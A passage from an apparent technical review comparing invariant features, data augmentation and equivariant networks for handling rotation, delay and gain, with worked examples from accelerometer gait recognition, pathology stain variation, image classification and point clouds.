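Instead of describing the readings without reference to axes, a designer can choose axes that turn with the data. Yurtman and Barshan do this with the singular value decomposition, which writes any window as

X = UΣWᵀ

The three columns of U are perpendicular directions, called principal axes. The readings are strongest along the first, and the second is the strongest direction perpendicular to it. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the strength along each axis, and Wᵀ holds the course of the signal over time. Yurtman and Barshan discard U and keep ΣWᵀ, which equals UᵀX, the original readings expressed along the principal axes. For a rotated device,

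RX = (RU)ΣWᵀ

so the principal axes turn with the device and ΣWᵀ stays the same. This is a form of canonicalization, moving every input to one standard version of itself before processing it. The output is again three series of N numbers, which any existing classifier for motion data can take as input. If a unit also contains a gyroscope or magnetometer, Yurtman and Barshan scale the sensors to equal variance and compute one set of axes for all of them.

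However, the decomposition does not determine which direction along each axis is positive. Reversing a column of U and the matching row of Wᵀ leaves their product unchanged, so the same window has eight equally valid versions, four of them mirror images of the other four. One convention that settles this is to make the largest reading along each of the first two axes positive, then point the third axis so that the three form a right-handed set. The aligned signal then loses only the device's orientation and keeps the handedness that the Gram matrix loses. But under this convention, a tiny change in the data can reverse or swap axes when two candidates are nearly tied.

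Researchers have also criticized principal-axis alignment as a statistical method that needs plenty of data to estimate stable axes. This objection doesn't affect the proof, which holds for a window of any length. But two windows from the same walk differ slightly, so their principal axes differ too, and the procedure rotates the windows by slightly different amounts.

Aligning recordings to each other avoids part of this problem. Subramanian and Sarkar (2019), in *Evaluation of Algorithms for Orientation Invariant Inertial Gait Matching*, compared several methods on two large gait datasets. With freely oriented devices and no correction, the average equal error rate was 26.4%. Lengths, principal axes, cross products and a reduced form of the inner-product image each lowered it to about 23%. The Kabsch method, which finds the rotation that best fits one recording to another, lowered it to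 20.2%. Ngo and colleagues estimate the rotation and the timing together, using lengths for an initial match in time. Without that initial match, their algorithm was inaccurate and unstable. Methods of this kind need a stored recording for comparison, so they are better suited to checking a phone owner's identity than to computing features for an arbitrary classifier.

### Rotation, delay and gain together

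Kobayashi, Hasida and Otsu (2011), in *Rotation Invariant Feature Extraction from 3-D Acceleration Signals*, found a feature that removes rotation and delay exactly, with no axes to estimate and no strides to detect. It is a Gram matrix of waves instead of readings. They first apply the Fourier transform to each axis separately. For each frequency ω this gives a vector f(ω) of three complex numbers, one per axis. The vectors for n frequencies form the columns of a 3 × n matrix F, and the next step is to compute

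H = F*F

where F* is the transpose of F with every entry replaced by its complex conjugate. The entry in row j and column k is H_jk = f(ω_j)* f(ω_k). The features are the absolute values |H_jk| on and above the diagonal, n(n + 1)/2 numbers in all.

The diagonal entry H_jj is the power at frequency ω_j summed over the three axes. An off-diagonal entry measures how much the waves at two frequencies move along the same direction. Maruyama's feature takes lengths before the Fourier transform, so it merges the axes before separating the frequencies. Kobayashi and colleagues separate the frequencies first, which preserves the angles between the waves.

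The proof for rotation has three steps. If the device turns, s(t) becomes R s(t), and

f(ω) becomes R f(ω), because the Fourier transform is a weighted sum over time and R is the same at all times;

F becomes RF, because this holds for every column;

H becomes F*RᵀRF = F*F = H, because RᵀR = I.

For a delay of τ, the steps are

f(ω) becomes e^(−iωτ) f(ω), as for any delayed signal;

H_jk becomes e^(iω_jτ) · e^(−iω_kτ) · H_jk, because the first factor of H_jk is conjugated;

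|H_jk| stays the same, because both exponentials have absolute value 1.

Gain takes one more operation, which Kobayashi and colleagues did not include. A gain of a multiplies every f(ω) by a, and hence every entry of H by a². The trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries, grows by the same factor, so

a²|H_jk| / (a² · trace H) = |H_jk| / trace H

The normalized feature is therefore invariant to every change of the form x(t) = a · R · s(t − τ), provided the delay is circular within the window. The transfer guarantee applies to any classifier trained on this feature.

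A small example shows why the off-diagonal entries matter. When people walk, they bounce up and down once per step but sway from side to side once per stride, which is half as often. Suppose a recording has only two frequencies, with f₁ = (3, 0, 0) for the sway and f₂ = (0, 4, 0) for the bounce. In a second recording, f₁ is the same but both waves run along the same line, so f₂ = (4, 0, 0).

| | Perpendicular waves | Parallel waves |
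|---|---|---|
| Power at each frequency | 9 and 16 | 9 and 16 |
| Off-diagonal entry | 0 | 12 |
| Power after dividing by the trace, 25 | 0.36 and 0.64 | 0.36 and 0.64 |
| Off-diagonal entry after dividing | 0 | 0.48 |

The recordings have the same power spectra, so a classifier that receives only the diagonal cannot distinguish them. If we turn the device by 90 degrees about its z axis, double the gain and delay the signal until f₁ has shifted by a quarter of a cycle and f₂ by half a cycle, the parallel waves become f₁ = (0, −6i, 0) and f₂ = (0, −8, 0). Their off-diagonal entry is −48i, with absolute value 48, and the trace is 36 + 64 = 100. The feature is still 48/100 = 0.48.

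### What the feature discards

The feature no longer contains absolute directions. For example, H_jj at frequency zero is the same whether the wearer stands or lies down. But it still contains some information about direction relative to gravity. The average reading f(0) points mostly along gravity, so its inner product with f(ω) at another frequency measures how vertical the wave at that frequency is, much like the a_vert of Hizeh and colleagues.

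The features also lose handedness. The proof uses only RᵀR = I, which holds for reflections too, so a movement and its mirror image have identical features. This can help when someone moves a watch to the other wrist, but it is a defect if the task is to tell left turns from right turns.

Taking absolute values also discards all the phases in H, which is more than invariance to delay requires. If the frequencies are equally spaced, a delay shifts the phases of H₁₂ and H₂₃ by the same amount. The product of H₁₂ and the conjugate of H₂₃ is therefore invariant to delay and keeps their relative phase, as the bispectrum does for a single channel. Without such terms, a movement played backwards has the same features as the original, because reversing a real-valued signal only replaces each H_jk with its conjugate.

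Dividing by the trace also removes overall strength. This is the right choice if sensors differ in calibration, but it makes a vigorous movement indistinguishable from a gentle one of the same shape. A designer who trusts the calibration can leave the division out.

### The gait experiment

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the feature, without division by the trace, on identifying people by their walk. They collected 2,331 recordings from 58 people, with 4 to 106 recordings per person, as they walked freely in daily life with an iPhone in hand. They cut each recording into overlapping windows of 70 readings, or about two seconds. They then reduced the features to 57 dimensions with Fisher discriminant analysis, a linear method that finds directions that separate the classes well. The classifier assigned each window to the person whose average features were nearest, and a vote across each recording's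 windows determined the person identified.

They tried taking logarithms before classification. Clothing between the body and the phone can damp some frequencies more than others, which multiplies H_jk by one unknown factor for ω_j and another for ω_k. Taking logarithms lets a linear method cancel these factors, as it does with a microphone's coloring. This clearly improved the diagonal entries but made the off-diagonal entries slightly worse. The average reading harmed the diagonal entries but helped the off-diagonal entries, where it supplies the comparison with gravity.

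The best version combined the logarithms of the diagonal entries, excluding the average reading, with the plain off-diagonal entries, including the average reading. It identified people more accurately than the diagonal alone. This is the most informative comparison in the study because both versions are equally invariant but keep different amounts of information. The combined version also beat wavelet features computed after principal-axis alignment and simple statistics based on an estimated direction of gravity. Its accuracy was between 45% and 50% (Abdrabou, 2018), compared with 1.7% for random guessing among 58 people. This accuracy is far too low for a security system, although the recordings were short and uncontrolled.

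Ngo and colleagues later criticized the feature for its size. A window of 70 readings has 36 distinct frequencies, counting zero, so its 210 numbers can produce up to 666 features. Many of these must be redundant, and a method that selects among them depends on the quality of its training data. Ngo and colleagues also expect frequency-based features to perform worse when walking speed varies. The group for which the proofs hold does not include time-warps, which Fourier magnitudes handle badly.

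Kobayashi and colleagues also argued against augmentation. An earlier gait analyzer had used it, adding artificially rotated signals to its training data. They argued that high robustness requires so much augmentation that the training distribution becomes complex and the classifier is hard to train. The argument is very strong for a classifier like theirs, which compares averages. The average of a reading over all possible rotations is zero, so full augmentation gives every person the same average raw signal, and the classifier can't tell people apart. A network that can learn curved boundaries between classes does not have this problem. Kobayashi and colleagues did not test an augmented classifier, so their experiment doesn't show how much augmentation would have helped such a network.

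## The case for augmentation: learning the invariance from transformed data

Kobayashi and colleagues' objection is much weaker for neural networks, where augmentation is often the default. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes augmentation as the simplest way to make a network approximately equivariant, and cites AlphaFold 3, a large system that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, as a successful example.

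### The procedure and its loss

At each training step, the computer applies a random transformation g to each labeled example in a batch and updates the network as if the results were ordinary data. If transforming the input changes the correct output, the computer transforms the output too. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) uses this procedure as a baseline for networks that turn a coarse map of a fluid's velocity into a finer one. Each time an example comes up, the computer draws one of the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself and applies it to both the coarse input and the fine target, so the network eventually trains on each example in many orientations.

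For a classifier the label stays the same, and the procedure minimizes

L_aug(f) = E_(x,y) E_g [ ℓ(f(g·x), y) ]

where the inner average runs over the transformations the designer has chosen. This is the ordinary training loss with an extra average over part or all of each orbit.

If ℓ is the squared error, the inner average splits into two parts. Let f̄(x) be the average of f(g·x) over g. Then

E_g (f(g·x) − y)² = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var_g f(g·x)

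Suppose the correct output is 1 and a network gives 0.9 for the upright copy of an input and 0.5 for the rotated copy. The average squared loss is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13. Of this, 0.09 comes from the mean output being 0.7 instead of 1, and 0.04 comes from the difference between the two outputs. Augmentation therefore penalizes a lack of invariance even though the loss has no explicit invariance term.

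In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) used the equivariant version of this split to measure how fast ordinary networks learn rotational equivariance. They trained three networks on molecular tasks, such as predicting the force on each atom. The part of the loss due to imperfect equivariance fell to 2% or less of the total on held-out data within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, which took minutes. For the force predictor, it fell to 0.1% a quarter of the way through the first pass over 950,000 examples. But the share later rose to about 6% at one noise level in a protein model, and the error kept growing when the force predictor had only 500 or 5,000 training examples.

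Shen and colleagues chose tasks whose outputs rotate with the molecule. They regard built-in symmetry as relatively uncontroversial where the output should be invariant, because invariant features are informative and quick to compute. Their results are therefore better evidence that augmentation can replace equivariant networks than that it can replace the features described in the previous sections.

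### Consistency penalties and test-time averaging

A designer who wants more invariance than the augmented loss produces can add a consistency penalty, a term that grows when the network's outputs for two copies of an input differ:

L_aug(f) + λ · E [ h(f(x), f(g·x)) ]

Here h measures the difference between the outputs and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The classification loss trains the network to give each copy the right label, while the penalty trains it to give both copies the same output, including the probabilities of the wrong labels. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, tried several choices of h, including the squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They either drew g at random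 or searched for a transformation that the network handled badly, for example by drawing ten and keeping the worst.

Test-time averaging transforms each new input in several ways, runs the trained network on every copy and averages the outputs. If the average includes every transformation in a finite group, the result is exactly invariant, because transforming the input first only changes the order of the terms. However, with 24 rotations the network has to run 24 times for every input. For a continuous group such as SO(3), the average can include only a sample of the rotations, so the invariance is usually approximate.

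### Reasons to augment

Augmentation changes the data without changing the network's architecture. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, point out that most well-established architectures are not equivariant, so a designer who wants an equivariant one has to build it for the specific symmetry. With augmentation, the designer can keep the established network and add a few lines of code that rotate its inputs.

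Augmentation also works when a transformation preserves the label only over a limited range. A handwritten 6 tilted by 20 degrees is still a 6, but after half a turn it looks like a 9. If a function is exactly invariant to turns of up to 30 degrees for every input, then nine turns of 20 degrees in a row don't change its output either, so it gives the 6 and the 9 the same label. A network trained on digits tilted by up to 30 degrees can instead learn to recognize slightly tilted digits without treating all orientations as equal.

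The transformations also do not have to form a group, which would require each one to have an inverse. Blurring an image or adding random noise discards detail that no second transformation can restore. In *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) used both, along with elastic distortions that imitate variation in tissue shape. A designer would struggle to find useful features that are exactly invariant to all of these transformations, but can easily simulate each one.

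A network trained with augmentation runs as fast as one trained without it, but training can take much longer. Yang and colleagues found that searching 20 transformations per image instead of 10 about tripled the training time for little benefit.

### The linear case

In linear regression, augmenting over a whole group gives exactly the same estimator as regressing on invariant features. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) prove this for ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖β‖² on the size of the weights β.

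Let the group act on the input x by rotations or reflections. Split x into x₀, the part that no member of the group changes, and x₁, the perpendicular remainder, and split the weights into β₀ and β₁ in the same way. The prediction for a transformed input is then

(g·x)ᵀβ = x₀ᵀβ₀ + (g·x₁)ᵀβ₁

Averaged over the whole group, g·x₁ is zero. (The average would itself be unchanged by the group, and x₁ contains no such part.) When we square the error and average over g, the cross term therefore vanishes:

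E_g (y − (g·x)ᵀβ)² = (y − x₀ᵀβ₀)² + E_g ((g·x₁)ᵀβ₁)²

The last term is never negative and is zero when β₁ = 0. Setting β₁ = 0 also minimizes the ridge penalty, because ‖β‖² = ‖β₀‖² + ‖β₁‖². The problem then reduces to ordinary ridge regression of y on x₀, the invariant features.

For raw accelerometer readings under all rotations, x₀ is empty because only the zero vector is unchanged by every rotation. The augmented regression then learns nothing from the readings, a failure that follows from Kobayashi and colleagues' argument. If the inputs are instead the squares and products of the three readings (x², y², z², xy, xz and yz), the only combination that every rotation leaves unchanged is x² + y² + z², up to a constant factor. Augmentation over SO(3) would therefore lead the regression to the squared length, the feature that designers of gait recognition systems chose by hand.

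Lawrence and colleagues also calculate the benefit. Suppose there are n training samples and d features, of which d₀ are invariant, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². The excess risk is the expected squared error of the predictions beyond the unavoidable noise. The formulas below hold for normally distributed inputs, no ridge penalty and n > d + 1 (the under-parameterized case). The last column is for n = 100, d = 30, d₀ = 10 and σ² = 1.

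| Method | Excess risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | σ²d / (n − d − 1) | 30/69 = 0.43 |
| Ordinary regression with test-time averaging, symmetric data | σ²d₀ / (n − d − 1) | 10/69 = 0.14 |
| Full augmentation, or invariant features | σ²d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1) | 10/89 = 0.11 |

Augmentation cuts the excess risk by almost three quarters because the regression no longer uses data to estimate 20 weights whose true value is zero. This holds even if some orientations are more common than others in the data. When there are more features than samples, augmentation can also do harm.

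How well test-time averaging works depends more on the data. The figure of 0.14 assumes that all versions of an input are equally likely. If each invariant feature instead has a correlation of 0.9 with a different non-invariant one, Lawrence and colleagues' general formula gives an excess risk of 0.76, worse than ordinary regression. When two features nearly duplicate each other, the regression can overestimate one weight and underestimate the other with little effect on its predictions. Averaging removes the non-invariant feature of each pair, so the errors no longer cancel.

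In this setting, augmentation and invariant features are the same estimator, so in theory a designer could choose between them on convenience alone.

### Finite samples and nonlinear networks

The proof requires g·x₁ to average to zero, which it seldom does over a few random transformations. When it doesn't, the cross term remains, and the regression can lower its loss by giving some weight to non-invariant features. Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman (2026), in *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models*, prove that with random rotations the departure from symmetry shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of rotations, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

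Choosing the rotations systematically works better than choosing them at random. Four quarter turns average any vector in the plane to exactly zero, whereas four random turns usually do not. Klintebäck and colleagues show that a suitable set of rotations and weights, known as a quadrature rule, makes polynomial models exactly symmetric. They need exact symmetry because they simulate moving particles, where a slight asymmetry in the learned energy can build up until angular momentum is no longer conserved. They also show that finding a molecule's resting shape does not require exact symmetry. Classification is usually closer to this second task, since a slight change in a classifier's scores changes the label only near a boundary between classes.

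Nonlinear networks are a harder problem. In the linear model, invariant and non-invariant features have separate weights, and the loss pushes the non-invariant weights to zero. In a deep network, the same weights affect both kinds of feature, and training constrains the outputs only on transformed copies of the training data, so the network can still treat two orientations of an unfamiliar input differently. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) notes that augmenting the data has been proven equivalent to restricting the model for linear and kernel models and for networks without nonlinearities, but not for ordinary networks.

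Measurements inside an ordinary network suggest that it learns the invariance only partly. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, trained an 18-layer image classifier with and without small random rotations, shifts and size changes. They scored the invariance of its internal features, with 1 meaning unchanged. In the deepest layer they examined, augmentation raised this score from about 0.28 to 0.41 and their equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62, so the network did not become more invariant simply by discarding geometric information.

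Gerken and Kessel prove a much stronger result for ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks trained from different random starting weights. If the networks are infinitely wide and the augmentation includes every member of a finite group, the average is exactly equivariant. This holds throughout training and for every input, however different from the training data, although individual networks need not be equivariant. The 2024 follow-up on ensembles extends the result to networks of finite width and to random augmentation. Its proof shows that, before training, a network that favors one orientation is exactly as likely as its counterpart that favors another, and that training on symmetric data preserves this balance, so the biases cancel in the average. The argument fails if the architecture itself favors an orientation, for example through lopsided filters. *Equivariant Neural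 Tangent Kernels* (2024) adds that, at infinite width, the average of an ensemble trained with augmentation matches that of an ensemble of networks with the symmetry built in.

These theorems concern an average over infinitely many networks, but Gerken and Kessel found that an average over 100 comes close. They trained networks only on small pictures of clothing in 16 orientations, then tested them on handwritten digits. On average, the ensemble gave 15.24 of a digit's 16 orientations the same label as the unrotated digit, compared with 12.77 for a single augmented network and 15.08 for a network that was equivariant by design. The equivariant network fell short of 16 because rotating a grid of pixels by less than a quarter turn requires interpolation. The test measures consistency, not accuracy, because no digit has a correct clothing label. An ensemble of 100 networks also loses one of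 augmentation's main advantages, since all 100 have to run on every input.

### Tilted and shifted photographs

The best-known experiments in favor of augmentation are several years old. In 2019, Yang and colleagues compared augmentation with networks designed for spatial invariance on a deliberately hard test. They tried 775 combinations of rotation (up to 30 degrees) and shift (up to 3 pixels) on each image, and counted the image as correct only if the network was right every time. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and SVHN, a set of house numbers. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler version.

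| Network and training | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, original | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rotations | 92.11 | 9.52 | 95.48 | 18.85 |
| Ordinary, random rotations and shifts | 89.93 | 58.29 | 93.97 | 82.60 |
| The same with a consistency penalty | 89.47 | 73.22 | 96.23 | 90.92 |
| Penalty, worst of ten transformations | 90.41 | 77.47 | 96.13 | 92.71 |
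| Equivariant, random rotations | 93.08 | 71.64 | 95.05 | 84.90 |

In the worst case, plain augmentation did worse than the equivariant network, but augmentation with the penalty did better. The penalty even improved accuracy on the original house-number images. Yang and colleagues attribute this to natural variation in the numbers' orientation, which makes tolerance of tilts useful there too.

However, the comparison was slightly uneven. The equivariant network in the table has quarter turns, mirror images and shifts built in, but not turns of 10 or 20 degrees. Without rotated training images, its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 16.85%. Yang and colleagues did not train it with the consistency penalty, and they chose the penalty's weight using worst-case accuracy on the test set, which somewhat favors the penalized networks. The experiment shows that a penalty can make up for a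 missing architectural invariance over a small range of transformations, but it is weaker evidence about architectures that have the right invariance or about the two methods combined.

### Stained tissue

Pathologists stain tissue with dyes before examining it under a microscope, and each laboratory's slides have slightly different colors. The traditional remedy is stain normalization, a form of canonicalization that adjusts every image to a standard color distribution. Stain augmentation instead varies the colors at random during training.

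In 2019, Tellez and colleagues compared 38 combinations of color augmentation and normalization. They trained networks on slides from one medical center for four tasks, such as detecting tumor cells in lymph nodes, and tested them on nine outside datasets, most of them from other centers. The best combination used color augmentation without normalization. Normalization without color augmentation did poorly, although it was better than using neither. Several combinations that used both came close to the best, so performing well required color augmentation but not normalization. Normalization was also slow, taking between 22 and 218 minutes for a large slide.

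These normalizers estimate the correction from each image, and the estimate can be wrong, so the experiment is evidence against imperfect canonicalization but not against exactly invariant features. Conversion to grayscale, which removes differences in hue, was the closest thing to an invariant feature in the study. When combined with random changes of brightness and contrast, it ranked above every combination that used the two classical normalizers. It ranked below the best color-augmented networks, probably because color carries some useful information about the tissue.

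Later work on pathology foundation models, large networks pretrained on many slides, has not settled the matter. In *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025), normalization raised one model's accuracy from 78.1% to 87.9% on one outside dataset but lowered another model's from 72.2% to 58.9% on a different outside dataset. *SemaNorm* (2026) argues that normalization is still valuable if it preserves the shapes in the tissue. Its normalizer is trained to restore images whose colors have been randomly altered, which Tellez and colleagues had also tried. *FedStain* (2026) describes another hybrid, RandStainNA, which randomly varies the color statistics used for normalization.

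*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses real variation instead of artificial variation. It makes a small update to existing foundation models using matched images that differ in stain or scanner, which improved performance on most of the tasks tested. The method resembles a consistency penalty, but it does not require anyone to guess in advance how laboratories differ.

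### Turned sensors

*Device Orientation Independent Human Activity Recognition Model for Patient Monitoring* (Caramaschi, Papini and Caiani, 2023) applied augmentation to the accelerometer problem. Hospital patients often wear a monitor on a cord or in a gown pocket, where it can tilt. Caramaschi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on data from 15 volunteers to recognize walking, climbing stairs, descending stairs, using a wheelchair and staying still. To augment the data, they added copies rotated by up to 180 degrees, in steps of 20, about one of two horizontal axes at a time. They kept only a random ninth of the data for each rotation, so the training set tripled.

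They then tested both versions on people absent from the training data, four from the same study and 20 from an earlier one. In the small-rotation test, they tilted the signals by 2 to 15 degrees about both horizontal axes at once. In the large-rotation test, they rotated them by up to 360 degrees about one of three axes. The scores are median F1.

| Test | Same study, not augmented | Same study, augmented | Earlier study, not augmented | Earlier study, augmented |
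|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original signals | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Small rotations | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Large rotations | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Augmentation recovered much of the lost performance without measurably reducing performance on the original signals. It also worked for tilts about two axes at once, although each training copy had been turned about only one. The result was weakest for turns about the vertical axis, which the training copies did not include. For the 20 people from the earlier study, augmentation made no significant difference on these turns, but they had reduced performance only slightly to begin with.

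The results for small rotations are the most persuasive part of the study, because a monitor on a cord tilts by 10 degrees far more often than it turns upside down. However, the test rotations were artificial, like those used in training. Caramaschi and colleagues also did not compare augmentation with invariant features, which they list as future work.

A more recent system, described in *Robust In-the-Wild Exercise Recognition from a Single Wearable*, uses both. The team, which entered it in a 2025 exercise-recognition challenge, first inspected the training data and found that two participants had worn their devices on the wrong wrist and two others had worn the left device upside down. The team added copies of the data with these errors, a reversed axis and a half turn, instead of covering all rotations. They also gave the classifier the lengths of the readings, alongside features that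 keep the direction of gravity. The system scored 58.8% macro-F1 on new people across 18 exercises and a class for inactivity. The team did not test it without the augmentation or without the lengths, so it is unclear how much either contributed.

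## The case for equivariant networks: carrying the transformation through the layers

Advocates of equivariant networks agree that designers should build in a known symmetry, but they would remove the transformation in the last step of the computation, not the first. They object that early invariance can lose information about how an input's parts are arranged. Suppose a face detector computes one rotation-invariant feature for each eye, one for the nose and one for the mouth. Turning only the mouth upside down changes none of these features, so the detector can't distinguish the result from an ordinary face. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, conclude that invariant features make it impossible to determine whether parts are in the right spatial configuration. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) similarly objects that pooling,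 the usual way to make a network tolerate small shifts, discards the exact positions of the parts.

The objection applies only when a designer makes each part invariant separately. Kobayashi and colleagues compute their feature from the whole window, and the feature keeps the angles between waves. Sometimes the relative orientation of the parts is a nuisance, as when people strap on several sensors one by one, and TRI-HAR is designed to remove it.

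### Group convolution

An ordinary convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels underneath and sums the products. Shifting the image shifts the resulting map of outputs. Rotating the image changes the outputs less predictably, because the filter does not rotate with it. Cohen and Welling generalized convolution so that a quarter turn also has a known effect on the outputs.

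The first layer applies each filter at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, producing four maps per filter. Rotating the image by 90° rotates all four maps by 90° and moves each to the next orientation's position, with the 270° map moving to the 0° position. For example, a stroke that matched the 0° filter now matches the 90° filter.

In the later layers, filters extend over orientation as well as position. Each filter has four planes of weights, one for each of the four maps it receives. To compute its output for an orientation r, the layer turns every plane by r and moves the planes along by the same number of places. It then multiplies and adds over all positions and all four orientations. In symbols,

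(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ_h f(h) · ψ(g⁻¹h)

where f is the layer's input, ψ is the filter, and g and h each stand for a shift combined with a quarter turn. Transforming the input by u replaces f(h) with f(u⁻¹h). Because the sum runs over the whole group, we can rename h as uh:

Σ_h f(u⁻¹h) · ψ(g⁻¹h) = Σ_h f(h) · ψ(g⁻¹uh) = (f ⋆ ψ)(u⁻¹g)

The output therefore moves in the same way as the input. The usual nonlinearity, ReLU, preserves this property because it acts on each number separately, replacing negative numbers with zero. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) adds that group convolutions are the only linear layers with this property.

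The last step takes the maximum over the four orientations and then pools over positions, which makes the output invariant.

A small example shows the benefit of carrying orientation through the layers. One image has a horizontal stroke on the left and a vertical stroke on the right, and another has two horizontal strokes. The first-layer filter gives 1 for a horizontal stroke and 0 for a vertical one. A stroke looks the same after half a turn, so each stroke appears in two of the four maps.

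| | Left stroke (0°, 90°, 180°, 270°) | Right stroke (0°, 90°, 180°, 270°) | Maximum over orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular strokes | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Parallel strokes | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 and 1 |

If the network takes the maximum immediately, the two images give the same values. Suppose instead that a second-layer filter adds the value at its center in the 0° map to the value one step to the right in the 90° map. Its largest output is 1 + 1 = 2 for the perpendicular strokes and 1 for the parallel strokes. If the perpendicular pair turns 90° counterclockwise, the right-hand stroke ends up above the other. The filter's 90° version adds the value at the center in the 90° map to the value one step up in the 180° map, which again gives 2. The final maximum is therefore 2 for the perpendicular pair and 1 for the parallel pair in all four orientations.

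Cohen and Welling tested the objection on 62,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary seven-layer network had an error rate of 5.03%. Group convolutions lowered it to 3.21% when the network made its features invariant after every layer by taking a maximum over orientations, and to 2.28% when it did so only at the end. Because the training digits were rotated in the same way as the test digits, the experiment measured how well the networks learned from limited data, not how they handled a distribution shift.

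Group convolutions also helped with the mostly upright photographs of CIFAR-10. Building quarter turns and mirror images into the convolutions of a 44-layer network reduced its error from 9.45% to 6.46%. When the training data was mildly augmented with mirror images and small shifts, the reduction was smaller, from 5.61% to 4.94%.

However, taking a maximum discards more than invariance requires. Karella, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal*, designed a network that makes its features invariant at every layer but keeps more information. At each position it computes complex numbers m₁, m₂ and so on, where turning the image by θ adds kθ to the phase of m_k. It keeps their magnitudes and the cosine of

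phase(m_k) − k · phase(m₁)

A rotation adds kθ to both terms, so the kθ cancels, much as a delay cancels in the bispectrum. This network was more accurate than a standard equivariant one on five of eight image datasets, including satellite photographs (85.77% against 84.02%). It was clearly less accurate on galaxy images (83.30% against 84.39%) and close on the other two. It also had fewer parameters and, on one dataset, took 98 seconds per pass through the training data instead of 227.

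Karella and colleagues infer that later layers can still recover relative orientation from how the invariant features are arranged in the image. For example, a long horizontal stroke produces a horizontal row of responses even if each response is invariant. The digit experiment is therefore better evidence against taking a maximum at every layer than against early invariance in general.

### Vector Neurons

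Group convolution needs a finite list of orientations, but SO(3) has infinitely many. *Vector Neurons* (Litany, Duan and colleagues, 2021), a method designed for point clouds, avoids the list by replacing each number inside a network with a three-dimensional vector that rotates with the object. A layer's C vectors form the rows of a matrix V, and rotating the object by R changes V to VR.

A linear layer multiplies V by a weight matrix W from the left. This mixes the vectors with each other but never mixes the x, y and z coordinates. Rotation does the opposite, so the order of the two operations doesn't matter:

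W(VR) = (WV)R

The layer cannot add a constant vector, because a constant would not turn with the object.

Applying ReLU to each coordinate would break the equivariance. It would turn (−1, 0, 0) into zero but leave (1, 0, 0) unchanged, although half a turn maps one onto the other. Litany and colleagues instead compute two vectors from the features, q = WV and k = UV, where W and U are learned weights. If q · k is at least zero, the output is q. Otherwise the layer removes the part of q that points against k:

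q − (q · k / ‖k‖²) · k

For q = (−3, 4, 0) and k = (1, 0, 0), the output is (0, 4, 0). After a quarter turn about the z axis, q is (−4, −3, 0), k is (0, 1, 0) and the output is (−4, 0, 0), which is the earlier output rotated by the same turn. The nonlinearity works because k turns with the object, so the inner product q · k does not change.

To classify an object, the network needs invariant numbers at the end, and it again gets them from inner products. The Gram matrix VVᵀ would have C² entries. Litany and colleagues instead have the network compute three more vectors that turn with the object and take the inner products of V with those, which gives only 3C entries. In effect, the three vectors are learned axes, and the network measures the features along them.

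They tested this on ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 classes, by converting two existing networks, PointNet and DGCNN. They compared the results with published methods, including RI-Framework, which uses rotation-invariant features. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Upright" means objects were rotated only about the vertical axis.

| Network | Upright in training and test | Upright in training, any rotation in test | Any rotation in both |
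|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 85.9 | 19.6 | 74.7 |
| PointNet with vectors | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| DGCNN | 90.3 | 33.8 | 88.6 |
| DGCNN with vectors | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| RI-Framework | 89.4 | 89.4 | 89.3 |

The middle column shows a large benefit from equivariance under a shift that the training data did not cover. Augmentation over all rotations recovered most of this benefit for DGCNN but still fell slightly short of the vector version. RI-Framework did about as well as the best equivariant network, so these results favor built-in invariance over augmentation but do not show that the invariance has to come at the end of the network. PointNet also lost 8.4 points on upright objects when converted to its vector version. That version had far fewer parameters and could not use the vertical direction as a cue, and the experiment does not separate these possible causes.

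Keeping the orientation helps more clearly when the output has to turn with the input. Litany and colleagues also reconstructed surfaces from 300 noisy points, a task that requires knowing which way the object faces. They measured the overlap between the reconstructed and true volumes. An ordinary network scored 71.4 on aligned objects but only 30.9 under unseen rotations. Augmentation raised the latter score to 58.2, and an equivariant encoder raised it to 69.3.

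### Networks without biases

For gain, a designer can make many ordinary networks equivariant by deleting some of their parameters. Most layers compute ReLU(Wx + b), where the bias b is a learned constant. Without b, multiplying the input by a positive number a gives

ReLU(W(ax)) = ReLU(a · Wx) = a · ReLU(Wx)

Each layer passes the factor a on to the next, so the whole network satisfies f(ax) = a · f(x). A bias breaks this property. For example, ReLU(2x − 1) is 1 at x = 1 but 19 at x = 10, whereas ReLU(2x) is 2 and 20. In a classifier without biases, scaling the input by a multiplies every class score by a, so the highest-scoring class stays the same.

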